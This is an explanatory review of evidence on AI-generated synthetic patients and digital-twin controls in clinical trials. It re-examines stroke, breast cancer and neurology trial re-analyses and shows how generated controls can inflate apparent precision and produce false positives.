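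*GLM Inference with AI-Generated Synthetic Data Using Misspecified Linear Regression* (2025) also reports success with a neural generator. Its method achieved coverage of about 93% to 96% for regression coefficients in simulated samples of 200 and 500.

Debiasing is useful for sharing confidential data, but it can't enlarge a control arm. In the census data, intervals from a million debiased records were about as wide as those from the real sample, which is the best the theory allows. The data holder also has to know in advance which quantity the analyst will estimate. As Kulynych and colleagues point out, a data holder who knows the planned analysis could run it on the real data and share the result.

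### Simulated trials with survival outcomes

Many cancer trials measure how long patients live, or how long they go without the disease getting worse. Some patients leave early or are still well when the trial ends, so investigators know only that the event (death or worsening) had not yet happened. Statisticians call this censoring. Earlier generators assumed that censoring was unrelated to the patient's condition. Chassat, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Valid Generative Clinical Trial Data with Survival Endpoints*, built a variational autoencoder without that assumption, which generates a patient's characteristics, event time and censoring time together.

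They simulated 100 trials, each with 300 treated patients and 300 controls, and varied the treatment effect from zero upwards. They trained the autoencoder on 100, 200 or all 300 of the controls and had it generate a full control arm of 300. On measures of similarity, it did better than two existing survival generators, one based on a generative adversarial network and the other also on an autoencoder. But all the methods, including their own, too often showed an effect when the treatment had none.

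Chassat and colleagues then generated 200 control arms per trial and kept the one whose survival curve was closest to that of the real controls used for training. When censoring was independent of patients' characteristics, a generator trained on 100 controls and used with this selection gave about the power expected from 300 real controls, which they call a genuine augmentation effect. The false positive rate remained somewhat too high, however, and rose with the amount of augmentation. Some of the apparent gain in power may come from this inflation, because a test that rejects too readily also detects more real effects. When event and censoring times both depended on patients' characteristics, the gain shrank or disappeared. The remaining inflation can't be measured precisely with only 100 trials, since a measured error rate of 5% has a standard error of about two percentage points. Also,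 if the real controls are unrepresentative by chance, selecting the generated arm closest to them preserves that error.

### Diffusion models and language models

Newer generators preserve treatment effects better than CTGAN and TVAE. Tao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distributional Fidelity*, trained CTGAN, TVAE and the diffusion model TabDDPM ten times each on a simulated randomised study with 2,000 training records. CTGAN severely distorted the estimated treatment effect, and TVAE distorted it less. TabDDPM came closest to the true effect, but its estimates were still biased.

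They also prove that generated data can closely resemble the real data overall and still give the wrong treatment effect. If only 1% of patients received the treatment, a generator could get all of their outcomes wrong and still match 99% of the data. The estimated effect could then be wrong by any amount. In the same way, a generator could reproduce ordinary test cases well but distort a rare kind of failure.

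To counter this, Tao and colleagues added a penalty to TabDDPM's training for any gap between the treatment effect in its output and the effect in the real sample. The typical error fell from 0.30 to 0.18 in a simulation with a true effect of −2, and from 0.23 to 0.09 in a nonlinear simulation with a true effect of 1. However, the penalty pulls the generator towards the estimate from the real sample, including that sample's own error. The study doesn't measure how often intervals contain the true effect, so it doesn't show whether diffusion models have solved the coverage problem.

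Language models usually bring in outside information, but their errors can cancel out and go unnoticed. In another of Hou and Wang's examples, a population consists of two equal groups, in which 30% and 70% agree with a statement, so 50% agree overall. A language model overstates agreement by ten points in both groups, but it also generates 70% of its people from the first group instead of half. Its overall figure is 52%, which looks accurate. If a researcher corrects only the mix of people, the figure rises to 60%.

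Average coverage can hide errors too. If a method's intervals contain the truth 99% of the time for nine-tenths of survey questions and 59% of the time for the rest, its average coverage is exactly 95%. A researcher with a question in the remaining tenth would get intervals that miss the truth 41% of the time, rather than the 5% the average suggests.

### Recruitment and use outside the simulation

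The studies that drew repeated samples all drew them at random from a fixed population. Trials don't recruit patients at random, and the first to enrol may come from different hospitals than later ones or be more seriously ill. Fernandes and colleagues warn that the effect seen in the first patients may not represent the effect in everyone the trial would eventually recruit. If so, a generator fitted to early controls would model the wrong population, and neither debiasing nor selecting the closest control arm would help, since both use the early controls as the standard.

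Good coverage in a simulation is therefore weaker evidence than a failure. If a method fails when the sample is random and the population never changes, investigators have little reason to expect it to work in a harder setting. The size of the failure may differ on other data, though. Decruyenaere and colleagues acknowledge that neural generators may be poorly suited to datasets with only a few variables, so CTGAN might perform better relative to Synthpop on records with hundreds of columns and complicated relations between them.

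The hospital with the sepsis detector has a similar problem. It could treat its 21,000 past records as a population, draw repeated samples from them and find that a corrected generator gives intervals with 95% coverage. That result would apply to the failure rate among past patients. If the hospital later opens a children's ward or changes its laboratory equipment, the failure rate may change, and resampling the old records would not reveal the change.

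## Completed trials re-run with generated patients

A finished trial is a harder test for a generator than a simulation is, because its patients came from real hospitals in a real order. Researchers remove some of the patients, fit a generator to the rest, replace the removed patients with generated ones and repeat the published analysis. They then compare the result with that of the complete trial. The complete trial's result has sampling error, so it only approximates the truth, but it is what the investigators would have obtained if recruitment had gone to plan.

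Two groups published such re-runs in 2025 and drew opposite conclusions. Fernandes and colleagues found that generated controls gave unreliable treatment effects. El Kababji, Mitsakakis and colleagues concluded in *Augmenting Insufficiently Accruing Oncology Clinical Trials Using Generative Models* that generated patients could rescue a cancer trial that had recruited only 60% of its target.

### Two stroke trials with most of the controls hidden

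Fernandes and colleagues used the International Stroke Trial (IST) and its successor IST-3, which tested a clot-dissolving drug in 3,035 patients. For IST, they compared the 9,720 patients who received aspirin with the 9,715 who did not. They kept every treated patient in both trials, but only the first 1,000 or 5,000 controls to enrol in IST and the first 380 or 760 of the 1,520 in IST-3. They fitted CTGAN or TVAE to those controls and used it to generate the rest. For each trained generator, they produced 999 sets of missing controls and averaged the results. Averaging removes the random variation of a single draw but not any error in the generator itself.

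In the complete IST, the share of patients who were dead or dependent was 1.2 percentage points lower with aspirin. With 1,000 real controls and the rest generated by CTGAN, the share was 0.4 points higher with aspirin. With 5,000 real controls, it was 2.0 points lower. When TVAE generated the rest instead, the share was 0.3 points lower with 1,000 real controls and 2.8 points lower with 5,000. The IST-3 results changed less, from a difference of 1.4 points in the complete trial to between 1.7 and 2.1 points in the four re-runs.

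How serious these changes are depends on the standard error, which the published table overstates. It lists 1.4 points for IST and 3.4 for IST-3. With arms of these sizes, the standard error of a difference between two shares is at most about 0.7 points in IST and 1.8 in IST-3, even if half the patients have the outcome, which is when the error is largest. The formula in the paper's appendix multiplies the standard error by 1.96, so the column holds half the width of a 95% confidence interval.

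The outcome rate confirms this. *Targeting aspirin in acute disabling ischemic stroke*, a pooled analysis of three aspirin trials, reports that 62.1% of IST patients had a poor outcome by six months. That rate gives a standard error of 0.70 points and a half-width of 1.36, so the interval for IST is from about 2.6 points lower to 0.2 points higher. Reading the 1.4 as a standard error would widen the interval to between 3.9 points lower and 1.5 points higher, and hide how close the trial came to a significant result.

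The paper is also inconsistent about when doctors measured the outcome. Its main text gives death or dependency at 14 days, but its appendix describes a variable for death or dependency at six months. IST's two primary outcomes were death within 14 days and death or dependency after six months, according to *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*. Only the six-month outcome includes dependency, and its 62.1% rate fits the reported interval.

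Fernandes and colleagues write that every trial completed after half the controls had enrolled showed a significant effect. With the half-widths read correctly, that is true of IST but not of IST-3, where the averaged effects of 1.7 and 2.0 points are well inside the half-width of 3.4, so neither is significant.

### How much of the error comes from hiding patients

The first controls to enrol are only one possible sample, so Fernandes and colleagues also drew 1,000 random sets of controls from each trial, trained a new generator on each set and completed the control arm as before. Neither complete trial had found a significant effect, yet up to 64% of the re-runs did. Up to 22% of the re-runs were incompatible with the complete trial, meaning the two confidence intervals did not overlap.

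These figures combine the generator's mistakes with an error that would exist without any generator. Suppose a generator reproduces exactly the outcome rate of the controls it was fitted to. The completed trial then has the same treatment effect as the kept controls alone would give. For 1,000 controls drawn at random from the 9,715 in IST, that effect typically differs from the complete trial's by

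√(0.235/1,000 × (1 − 1,000/9,715)) ≈ 0.0145

or 1.45 percentage points. Here 0.235 is the variance of an outcome with a 62.1% rate, and the last factor allows for the kept controls being part of the full arm. The observed error was 1.8 points with CTGAN and 2.2 with TVAE. Squared errors from independent sources add up, so chance in the choice of controls accounts for about 65% of CTGAN's squared error and 44% of TVAE's.

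The same reasoning predicts how often a faithful copy would produce a significant or incompatible result if the analyst counted every generated patient as real. The table compares these predictions with the observed results. The IST-3 predictions use the outcome variance implied by the trial's reported interval.

| Trial and real controls kept | Generator | Significant effect | Incompatible with full trial | Typical error (points) |
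|---|---|---|---|---|
| IST, 1,000 | CTGAN | 54% | 14% | 1.8 |
| IST, 1,000 | TVAE | 64% | 22% | 2.2 |
| IST, 1,000 | Faithful copy (calculated) | 49% | 6% | 1.5 |
| IST, 5,000 | CTGAN | 42% | 0% | 0.6 |
| IST, 5,000 | TVAE | 56% | 2% | 1.0 |
| IST, 5,000 | Faithful copy (calculated) | 37% | 0% | 0.5 |
| IST-3, 380 | CTGAN | 22% | 0.3% | 2.3 |
| IST-3, 380 | TVAE | 45% | 3% | 3.0 |
| IST-3, 380 | Faithful copy (calculated) | 18% | 0.1% | 2.1 |
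| IST-3, 760 | CTGAN | 5% | 0% | 1.3 |
| IST-3, 760 | TVAE | 9% | 0% | 1.3 |
| IST-3, 760 | Faithful copy (calculated) | 5% | 0% | 1.2 |

CTGAN does only slightly worse than a faithful copy on significance, while TVAE does clearly worse. Better networks could therefore remove most of the incompatible results in IST, but only a small share of the significant results.

The significant results come mainly from the analysis. If the investigators had compared the treated patients with 1,000 real controls alone, the proper standard error would have been 1.6 points, and about 9% of the random draws would have given a significant effect. Adding 8,715 faithfully generated controls and counting them as recruited patients raises that to 49%, even though the estimates are the same and only the claimed precision differs.

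Some of the significant results may be right about aspirin. *Targeting aspirin in acute disabling ischemic stroke* found that, across 39,166 patients in three trials, including IST, aspirin lowered the share with a poor outcome by 1.2 percentage points (interval 0.2 to 2.1). IST alone was probably too small to establish a real but modest benefit. Of the 543 significant CTGAN re-runs with 1,000 controls, 464 favoured aspirin. The other 79 showed harm from a treatment that probably helps, and an investigator with only one truncated trial could not know which kind of result they had.

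### Nine breast cancer trials

El Kababji and colleagues wanted to rescue trials in which recruitment stalls in every arm. They took nine completed trials, nearly all in breast cancer, with between 50 and 7,576 participants, and removed the last 10% to 50% of patients to enrol, including treated patients as well as controls. They generated replacements with a Bayesian network, a generative adversarial network, a variational autoencoder and sequential synthesis, which uses decision trees to generate each variable from those before it. They used the bootstrap as a baseline. They replaced the missing patients ten times with each method and combined the ten analyses into one result.

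They judged replication by four measures. Estimate agreement means that the new estimate lies inside the complete trial's 95% confidence interval. Decision agreement means that the two results have the same direction and the same verdict on significance. The standardized difference is the gap between the two estimates divided by a combined standard error, and they counted a value of up to 1.96 as success. Interval overlap is the proportion shared by the two confidence intervals, and they wanted at least 80%.

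Sequential synthesis did best. With up to 40% of patients replaced, its decision agreement was between 88% and 100%, and it passed the other three measures throughout. The bootstrap came second, with decision agreement of 78% to 89%. This casts doubt on whether the generator contributed much, because the bootstrap only repeats existing patients and so adds no information about new ones.

El Kababji and colleagues also report what happens if investigators drop the late patients, either 20% or 50% of the total, and generate no replacements. The table compares the scores. The percentages and averages in the dropped-patient columns are calculated from the paper's trial-by-trial results.

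| Measure | Sequential synthesis, up to 40% replaced | Last 20% dropped, none generated | Last 50% dropped, none generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate agreement | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Decision agreement | 88–100% | 89% | 78% |
| Standardized difference passed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average interval overlap | 80–92% | 90% | 81% |

A trial that discarded half its patients still gets a perfect score on two of the measures, so those measures cannot show that generating patients helped. Any benefit has to appear in decision agreement. Only nine analyses have a verdict to compare, so each one changes that measure by about 11 percentage points.

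Eight of those nine analyses found no significant effect in the complete trial. Always reporting "no significant effect", whatever the data, would therefore match the original results on significance 89% of the time. The definition of agreement also requires the effect to have the same direction, but the researchers don't seem to have enforced this for null results. In the largest trial, MA27, the estimated effect changed from 0.033 to −0.006 when they dropped half the patients, and they still counted it as agreement.

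The exception was REaCT-ILIAD, which compared the drug olanzapine with a placebo in 218 patients. Its effect was 0.52 with a standard error of 0.25, just past the threshold for significance. With half the patients removed and none generated to replace them, the effect was 0.39 with a standard error of 0.36, which was no longer significant. The result stayed significant with up to 40% of patients replaced using sequential synthesis, and up to 30% using the bootstrap. So the evidence that generated patients can preserve a positive finding comes from one small trial.

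Other details also weaken the test. One of the ten analyses only described a single group. The data for another trial, SWOG 0307, lacked the codes showing which treatment each patient had received, so the researchers compared survival between tumour types instead. They left the neural networks at their default settings, which they acknowledge may explain the poor results. All the generators had high fidelity but their replication scores differed, so fidelity did not indicate which one would reproduce the trial.

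### Why agreement with the full trial is a low bar

El Kababji and colleagues say that if two trials have equal precision and no bias, the estimate from one should fall inside the other's 95% interval 83% of the time. A score of 100% for estimate agreement looks impressive against this benchmark.

But the 83% applies to two separate groups of patients. Here, at least half of the patients in the re-run were also in the original trial, so chance variation in their outcomes affects both results. Suppose 60% of the patients stay and a faithful generator replaces the others in ten copies. The gap between the new and old estimates is then typically 0.84 times the complete trial's standard error, compared with 1.41 times for two separate trials, and the expected estimate agreement is about 98%. With only ten analyses, a generator that adds no information would most likely score 100%.

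The standardized difference test is even easier to pass. Its formula also treats the two sets of patients as separate, so it allows for a much larger gap than overlapping samples normally produce. Under the same assumptions, a faithful generator would fail about once in a thousand attempts.

None of the four measures tests whether the new confidence interval has the right width. A method could take its estimate from 60% of the patients but give it the interval width expected from all of them. The resulting interval would usually overlap heavily with the original, and the two significance results would usually match if the original effect was far from the significance threshold. But the interval would miss the true effect more often than a 95% interval should.

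A completed trial can't be used to measure coverage, because its true effect is unknown. Chassat and colleagues had the same problem when they applied their survival generator to four real phase 3 trials. On those trials, they could judge the generator only by resemblance to the real data, by survival curves and by privacy, and they had to rely on their simulations to measure type 1 error.

### A combining rule for patients nobody observed

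El Kababji and colleagues did try to account for the uncertainty of generation. They combined their ten copies with a rule designed for partially synthetic data. In its standard form, the rule takes the average variance reported by the copies and adds the variance between their estimates, divided by the number of copies:

reported variance = average variance + (variance between copies)/m

Statisticians developed this rule for survey data altered to protect confidentiality. For example, a statistics office that has surveyed 1,000 people might replace the highest incomes with generated values and publish several versions of the file. Because all 1,000 people answered the survey, and the office fitted the model that generates the values to their answers, it is reasonable to start from the sampling variance for 1,000 people and add a little for the replacement.

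In a stalled trial, the missing patients never enrolled. If a trial planned for N patients and a share r of them are generated, each copy reports a variance of about σ²/N, as though all N had taken part. With a faithful generator, the two variances compare as follows:

reported variance ≈ (σ²/N) × (1 + r/m)

true variance ≈ (σ²/N) × (1/(1 − r) + r/m)

With 40% of patients generated and ten copies, the bracketed terms are 1.04 and 1.71, so the reported standard error is about 22% too small. A test with a nominal 5% type 1 error rate then gives false positives about 13% of the time. With half the patients generated, the false positive rate is about 16%. Generating more copies does not fix this, because the difference between 1 and 1/(1 − r) does not depend on m.

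In REaCT-ILIAD, the standard error was 0.36 on the 109 patients left after half were removed. But applying this rule to data from a faithful generator would give a standard error of about 0.26, close to the 0.25 of the complete trial.

Multiple imputation, a method for data that really are missing, uses a different rule. For each copy of the data, the analyst redraws the model's parameters to reflect how uncertain they are given the observed patients, then includes the full variance between copies in the standard error. With many copies and no other information about the missing patients, the standard error returns to the one for the observed patients alone, as the information theorem requires.

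El Kababji and colleagues acknowledge part of this, citing simulations in which larger fully generated datasets added no power once the analysis used the proper adjustment. They say trials mixing real and generated patients need further study. The calculation above suggests that the apparent gain in mixed trials comes from using the wrong rule.

### Drift during recruitment

The first patients to enrol may differ from later ones, especially in a long trial with many hospitals. IST recruited in 467 hospitals across 36 countries, and according to *The International Stroke Trial database*, enrolment ran from 1991 to 1996, with a pilot phase up to 1993.

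Fernandes and colleagues suggest that drift may explain some of their errors, but chance could also explain them. With the first 1,000 controls and CTGAN, the estimate was 1.6 points from the full result, while random sets of 1,000 were typically off by 1.8 points. With the first 5,000 controls, the errors were somewhat larger than was typical for random sets of that size, at 0.8 points against 0.6 for CTGAN and 1.6 against 1.0 for TVAE. One sequence of patients isn't enough to tell whether that difference came from drift or chance.

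El Kababji and colleagues tested for drift by checking whether the treatment effect rose or fell steadily with the order of enrolment. They found no significant trend in seven analyses, and they offer this as a reason why generators trained on early patients worked. This is weak evidence, because an estimate of the change across the whole recruitment period is about 3.5 times as uncertain as an estimate of the treatment effect. In REaCT-BTA, a trial of 230 patients, the effect was −1.85 on the outcome scale, and the interval for the trend runs from a fall of about 7 to a rise of about 12 between the first patient and the last. For MA27, with 7,576 patients, the data are compatible with the hazard ratio (the event rate on one treatment divided by the rate on the other) having almost halved during the trial or risen by more than half.

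The trend test, which looks for a change in the treatment effect, also suits only one of the two designs. If recruitment stops in both arms at once, a general change in how ill the patients are affects both arms equally, so only a change in the treatment effect distorts the result. If recruitment stops only in the control arm, any change in the patients distorts the result too. Suppose a trial tests an ineffective drug, and the share of patients with a poor outcome is 60% in the first half of recruitment and 64% in the second. The treated arm ends up at 62%. If only the first half of the controls are real and the generator copies them, the control arm stays at 60%, and the drug appears to cause two extra poor outcomes per hundred patients. That is larger than the benefit of aspirin in IST, and the test used on the breast cancer trials would not detect the change in patients, because the treatment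 effect never changed.

### A larger set of cancer trials

Researchers at Ghent University reported a broader re-run in 2024 of 128 treatment comparisons from 115 phase 3 trials in solid tumours. They didn't have the original patient files, so they reconstructed individual survival times from the published survival curves. They then replaced either the control arm or both arms with generated patients, keeping the same number of patients in each arm. The generators were trained on complete arms, so the re-run didn't involve a recruitment shortfall.

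Unlike the breast cancer trials, this sample is balanced, with 56 comparisons that had found a significant benefit and 72 that had not. When only the control arm was replaced, Synthpop reproduced 96% of the significant findings but also made 28% of the non-significant results significant. For a survival version of the generative adversarial network, those figures were 98% and 44%. On average, both generators made the new treatments look better than they had in the real trials, by roughly 10% in the hazard ratio.

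A reversal of this kind means that the re-run disagrees with the original trial, which may itself have missed a real effect. The reversal also partly reflects chance in which patients were generated. If the original result was just short of significance, even a faithful replacement for the control arm would often make it significant. But investigators who used such a control arm would be exposed to the same chance, and a conventional analysis would not reveal it.

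The Ghent results also show that interval overlap is a poor measure of whether a re-run reproduces a trial's conclusion. With Synthpop controls, the new and original intervals overlapped by 85% on average, above the minimum of 80% that El Kababji and colleagues set, but more than a quarter of the non-significant trials became significant.

### How far the two studies conflict

The stroke and breast cancer studies disagree much less when judged by the same measure. In the random draws from IST-3, with half the controls kept and the rest generated by CTGAN, 95% of the re-runs agreed with the full trial that there was no significant effect, which is a success by the breast cancer study's standard. With the same generator and about half the controls kept, only 58% of the re-runs of IST agreed with the full trial.

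CTGAN was no less accurate on IST than on IST-3, with a typical error of about 0.4 times the half-width of the confidence interval in both trials. But IST's effect was almost at the threshold for significance, while IST-3's was well short of it. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that trials are designed to be barely large enough, so a result can be close to the threshold and small changes can move it across. Most of the breast cancer results were further from the threshold. Two were close to it, and both verdicts changed when the researchers simply dropped patients. A non-significant result in the trial ABCSG-12 changed when the last 20% of patients were removed, and the significant one in REaCT-ILIAD changed when the last half were removed.

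The same is true of verdicts on AI systems. Suppose the hospital with the sepsis detector hides 400 of its 1,000 test records, generates replacements from the other 600 and checks whether the estimated failure rate is still below a limit of 5%. With a faithful generator, the verdict will almost always hold if the full test set gives a failure rate of 3%, but it will reverse more than a third of the time if the full set gives 4.8%. A high rate of agreement across many systems might therefore only mean that most of them were far from the limit.

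Fernandes and colleagues replaced up to 90% of a control arm, while El Kababji and colleagues never replaced more than half of a trial. The generators differed too, and decision trees seem to suit small clinical tables better than neural networks do. The variational autoencoder performed poorly in the breast cancer trials, as TVAE did on the stroke data. A team that has to generate patients from a small trial therefore has good reason to choose sequential synthesis over CTGAN or TVAE. That choice reduces the error the generator adds, but not the error inherited from the sample.

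The studies conflict most over what investigators should do with a stalled trial. El Kababji and colleagues regard augmentation as an alternative to drawing conclusions from too few patients, and think it should be studied as a way to plan smaller trials from the start. They cite a median cost of about $100,000 per participant in cancer drug trials, so the incentive to enroll fewer patients is considerable. One co-author works for Aetion, which promotes sequential synthesis for this purpose.

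Kulynych and colleagues object that a replication study cannot validate the result of a trial that has stalled, because nobody will ever have data from the missing patients. Taken strictly, this objection would rule out learning from any track record. If a method's intervals had contained the true value as often as claimed across hundreds of varied trials, investigators would have some reason to trust it on the next one. The breast cancer study does not provide that record, and El Kababji and colleagues note that trials that fail to recruit may differ from the completed ones they studied.

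They also suggest a more modest use: a promising augmented result could support a request for money to continue recruiting, and real patients would then settle the question. But with a same-sample generator, the estimate is essentially the one the investigators already had from their enrolled patients, and the augmented analysis would make it look more certain to the funder than it is.

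## Virtual controls built from data outside the trial

A model trained on earlier trials or a disease registry can add information about untreated patients that a generator trained on the current trial's own data cannot. But its source patients may have enrolled years earlier, in other hospitals and with other background treatment, so today's patients may fare differently. The harm from such a mismatch depends on how investigators use the predictions. If they still randomise patients to a control arm and use the predictions to reduce uncertainty in the comparison, a poor model makes the estimated treatment effect less precise, but if the predictions replace the control arm, the model's error becomes part of that estimate.

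### Predictions as a covariate in a randomised trial

Prognostic covariate adjustment, or PROCOVA, keeps the randomised control arm. Investigators train a model on past control patients to predict a patient's outcome under the control treatment, and then freeze it. They run it on the baseline data of every patient in the new trial, in both arms, which gives each patient a prognostic score. After the trial they fit a regression. In its simplest form, without the other baseline characteristics that Yang includes, it is

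Yᵢ = β₀ + τTᵢ + β₁Sᵢ + εᵢ

Here Yᵢ is the observed outcome of patient i, Tᵢ is 1 for treated patients and 0 for controls, τ is the treatment effect, Sᵢ is the prognostic score, and εᵢ is the part of the outcome the equation doesn't explain. All the outcomes come from real patients, and the model contributes one number per patient, Sᵢ.

If the score's correlation with the outcome within each arm is ρ, the score accounts for a share ρ² of the outcome's variance, and adjusting for it reduces the variance of the estimated treatment effect to about 1 − ρ² times its unadjusted value. With a correlation of 0.5, investigators can reach the same precision with about a quarter fewer patients. With a correlation of 0.3, they need only about 9% fewer. Suppose a trial measures how much physical function patients lose in a year, on a scale where the standard deviation is 10 points. With 200 patients in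 each arm, the standard error of the difference between arms is 1 point. Adjusting for a score with a correlation of 0.5 lowers the standard error to 0.87 points, or investigators can keep it at 1 point with 150 patients in each arm.

Suppose the model is out of date and predicts that patients will lose 12 points, but with today's care they lose 10. Every prediction is two points too pessimistic in both arms, so the error cancels when the regression compares them. Errors that affect only some patients, such as older ones, also balance out on average, because randomisation spreads those patients across both arms. If the scores don't predict outcomes, the regression estimates β₁ close to zero and the result is about the same as without adjustment. Investigators still have to specify the analysis in advance and calculate the scores from baseline data alone, because a score that used later information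 could absorb part of the treatment's effect.

A bad model does the most damage when investigators have already reduced enrolment because they expected it to predict well. Suppose they expect a correlation of 0.5 between predicted and actual outcomes and enrol a quarter fewer patients, which should give them 80% power. If the correlation turns out to be 0.3, the power is about 72%. The risk of a false positive stays at 5%, but they are more likely to miss a drug that works.

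The gain was fairly small in AWARE, an Alzheimer's disease trial. Yang cites a retrospective analysis in which adjusting for digital-twin predictions lowered the residual variance of selected cognitive outcomes by about 9% to 15%. By the formula above, these reductions correspond to correlations of about 0.30 to 0.39.

Part of such a gain may be available without machine learning, since trial statisticians already adjust for single characteristics such as a patient's score at enrolment. If that characteristic has a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, adjusting for it removes 16% of the variance. Adjusting for a prognostic score with a correlation of 0.5 removes 25%, but the trial then needs only about 11% fewer patients than it would with the simpler adjustment. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022), companies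 should justify using PROCOVA by showing an advantage over the simpler adjustment. They can expect one if the model captures a nonlinear relationship that ordinary regression would miss.

### Predictions in place of the control arm

In a single-arm trial every patient gets the new treatment, and a digital twin can supply each patient's outcome under the control treatment. Yang gives a simple estimator of the effect:

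τ̂ = (1/n₁) Σ [Yᵢ − f̂(Xᵢ)]

The sum runs over the n₁ treated patients, and f̂(Xᵢ) is the model's prediction from patient i's baseline characteristics. If Y(0) is the outcome a patient would have had under the control treatment, the bias of this estimator is

bias = E[ E{Y(0) | X} − f̂(X) | T = 1 ]

This is the true expected outcome without the drug minus the predicted outcome, averaged over patients like those in the treated arm. Yang prints the two terms in the opposite order, which gives the right size for the bias but the wrong sign.

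The outdated model now makes a useless drug look effective. Suppose patients taking such a drug lose 10 points. The model predicts that they would have lost 12 without it, so the drug appears to reduce the loss by two points. With 200 treated patients and a correlation of 0.5, the calculated standard error is about 0.6 points, and about 90% of such trials would show a significant benefit. A larger trial would be even more likely to show one.

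The investigators can't detect the error from anything they measure in this trial. Patients on the drug lose an average of 10 points, which would happen if untreated patients lost 12 and the drug prevented a loss of two more, or if untreated patients lost 10 and the drug did nothing. Telling these cases apart would require untreated patients from the same population, and the trial has none. Testing the model on held-out patients from the old trials wouldn't reveal the error either, because those patients did lose 12 points.

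A change in diagnosis can bias the comparison as much as a change in care. FDA's *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023) gives the example of a genetic disorder that doctors used to recognise from its symptoms and can now detect earlier with genetic tests. Patients in the old records were diagnosed later, so they died sooner after diagnosis. Patients diagnosed by genetic test and given a new drug would appear to survive longer even if the drug had no effect.

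Investigators can also keep a small randomised control arm and supplement it with predictions, which Yang treats as a separate and less risky use. The real controls then provide a rough check on the model. In the example, investigators with 50 controls could estimate the model's average error with a standard error of about 1.2 points, so they would detect a two-point error only about 37% of the time.

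### The possible savings and the attempt to remove the bias

Leaving out the control arm could reduce the number of patients much more than PROCOVA does. In *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials*, Bertolini, Fuller and colleagues (2026) calculate that with a perfect model, a single-arm trial needs only a quarter as many patients as a randomised trial with two equal arms. In the example, 100 treated patients would give the same standard error of 1 point as a randomised trial of 400. Removing the control arm halves the trial from 400 patients to 200. Comparing the treated patients with predictions that have no sampling error halves it again, to 100.

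Real predictions have such errors because developers train the model on a limited number of patients. Bertolini and colleagues consider a flexible model whose error shrinks with the fourth root of that number. For the error to be negligible, the number of training patients would have to be much larger than the square of the number in the trial. A trial with 100 treated patients would need well over 10,000 past patients, more than are available for many diseases.

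They therefore recommend augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW), which also uses the real outcomes of historical control patients. AIPW averages the model's prediction errors for those patients, giving more weight to the ones who resemble the trial's participants, and subtracts that average from the estimated effect. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because, given enough data, its estimate is right if either the prediction model or the weighting model is correct. Testers of AI systems can make a similar correction with a small set of real verdicts.

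Weighting reduces the savings in trial size. In the two trials that Bertolini and colleagues re-analysed, the historical controls counted as only about 20% to 60% of their actual number, depending on the outcome, because many differed from the trial's patients. If 500 historical controls count as 200, the single-arm trial needs 200 treated patients to match the randomised trial of 400, a reduction of half instead of three-quarters.

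AIPW corrects the model against historical patients, so it can't correct for anything that has changed since. In the example, the historical patients lost 12 points and the model predicted 12, so the average miss is zero and the two-point error remains. The method gives the right answer only if the baseline data record every difference between the two groups that affects the outcome. Bertolini and colleagues say this may be their strongest assumption.

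### Two randomised trials re-analysed as single-arm trials

Bertolini and colleagues tested these methods on two trials that had found no benefit. The Celebrex trial gave celecoxib or a placebo to about 300 patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. The 2CARE trial tested coenzyme Q10 in about 600 people with early Huntington's disease, and its investigators stopped it early because success had become unlikely.

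The researchers analysed each arm separately as though it were a single-arm trial, comparing it with historical patients, digital twins or both. The correct treatment effect for the original control arm is zero, because those patients had received a placebo. The true effect for the treated arm is unknown, so they used the randomised trial's estimate as the standard. The table gives the average absolute error, as a percentage of the outcome's standard deviation.

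| Method | ALS, two outcomes at 12 months | Huntington's disease, four outcomes at 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Matching each patient to a similar historical patient | about 11% | about 20–23% |
| Weighting historical patients by similarity | about 11% | about 20–23% |
| Digital-twin predictions alone | about 11% | about 14% |
| AIPW | about 6% | about 14% |

All the confidence intervals in the ALS analysis included zero error, as did most of those for Huntington's disease. The estimates from weighting, predictions and AIPW also had lower variance than those from matching, typically by 40% to 60%.

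These results favour digital twins over matching, but they don't show that the bias is small enough to ignore. Some of the error is due to chance, since even an unbiased method with a standard error of 10% of a standard deviation would show an average absolute error of about 8%. The ALS figures may therefore contain little bias or a fair amount. In the earlier example, a true bias of 14% would amount to 1.4 points, and a useless drug tested on 200 patients with predictions as the only control would produce a significant result about 63% of the time.

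Bertolini and colleagues also made the test harder by resampling the historical patients so that fewer of them resembled the trial's participants. The error of all four methods grew, and the method that used only the predictions held up best. This supports their argument that a model can learn from a broad range of patients. But they resampled by measured baseline characteristics, so they did not test for changes in care or other unrecorded differences, which are the main danger in replacing a control arm.

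Other studies set a lower standard by comparing generated controls only with the records they came from. Elvatun, Knoors and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic data as external control arms in scarce single-arm clinical trials*, used Norwegian registry data on 645 patients with advanced lung cancer, 397 treated with chemotherapy and 248 with the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab. They fitted generators to the chemotherapy patients and checked whether the artificial patients gave survival curves and hazard ratios similar to those from the real ones. They concluded that artificial controls could viably replace the registry data. They wanted to protect privacy and avoid a long application for the real records, and the test suits those aims. But doctors had chosen each patient's treatment, so even a perfect copy of the chemotherapy group would preserve any bias in the original comparison.

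### Opposite advice from the same company

Bertolini and his four co-authors work at Unlearn.AI, a company that makes digital twins. Unlearn's *Summary of the EMA September 2022 Qualification Opinion for PROCOVA™* (2022) describes PROCOVA as the company's patent-pending procedure. But *Synthetic Control Groups Don’t Work*, an essay by Unlearn's founder and chief executive, Charles Fisher, rejects the use that his colleagues recommend. The essay is undated but quotes a report from March 2023. Jonathan Walsh, one of the five, also wrote a 2022 paper with Fisher and others on the statistics of prognostic adjustment.

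Fisher's argument applies to every trial without a randomised control arm, whether the controls come from an old trial, a matching procedure or an AI model. To attribute a difference to the drug, investigators need "special, unverifiable knowledge" that nothing else caused it. With a digital twin, they would have to know that the model generalises exactly to the new patients. Fisher says Unlearn was working on this idea in 2018, before it turned to improving randomised trials. The essay also states that "Digital twins are not synthetic controls", which the title of the 2026 paper contradicts.

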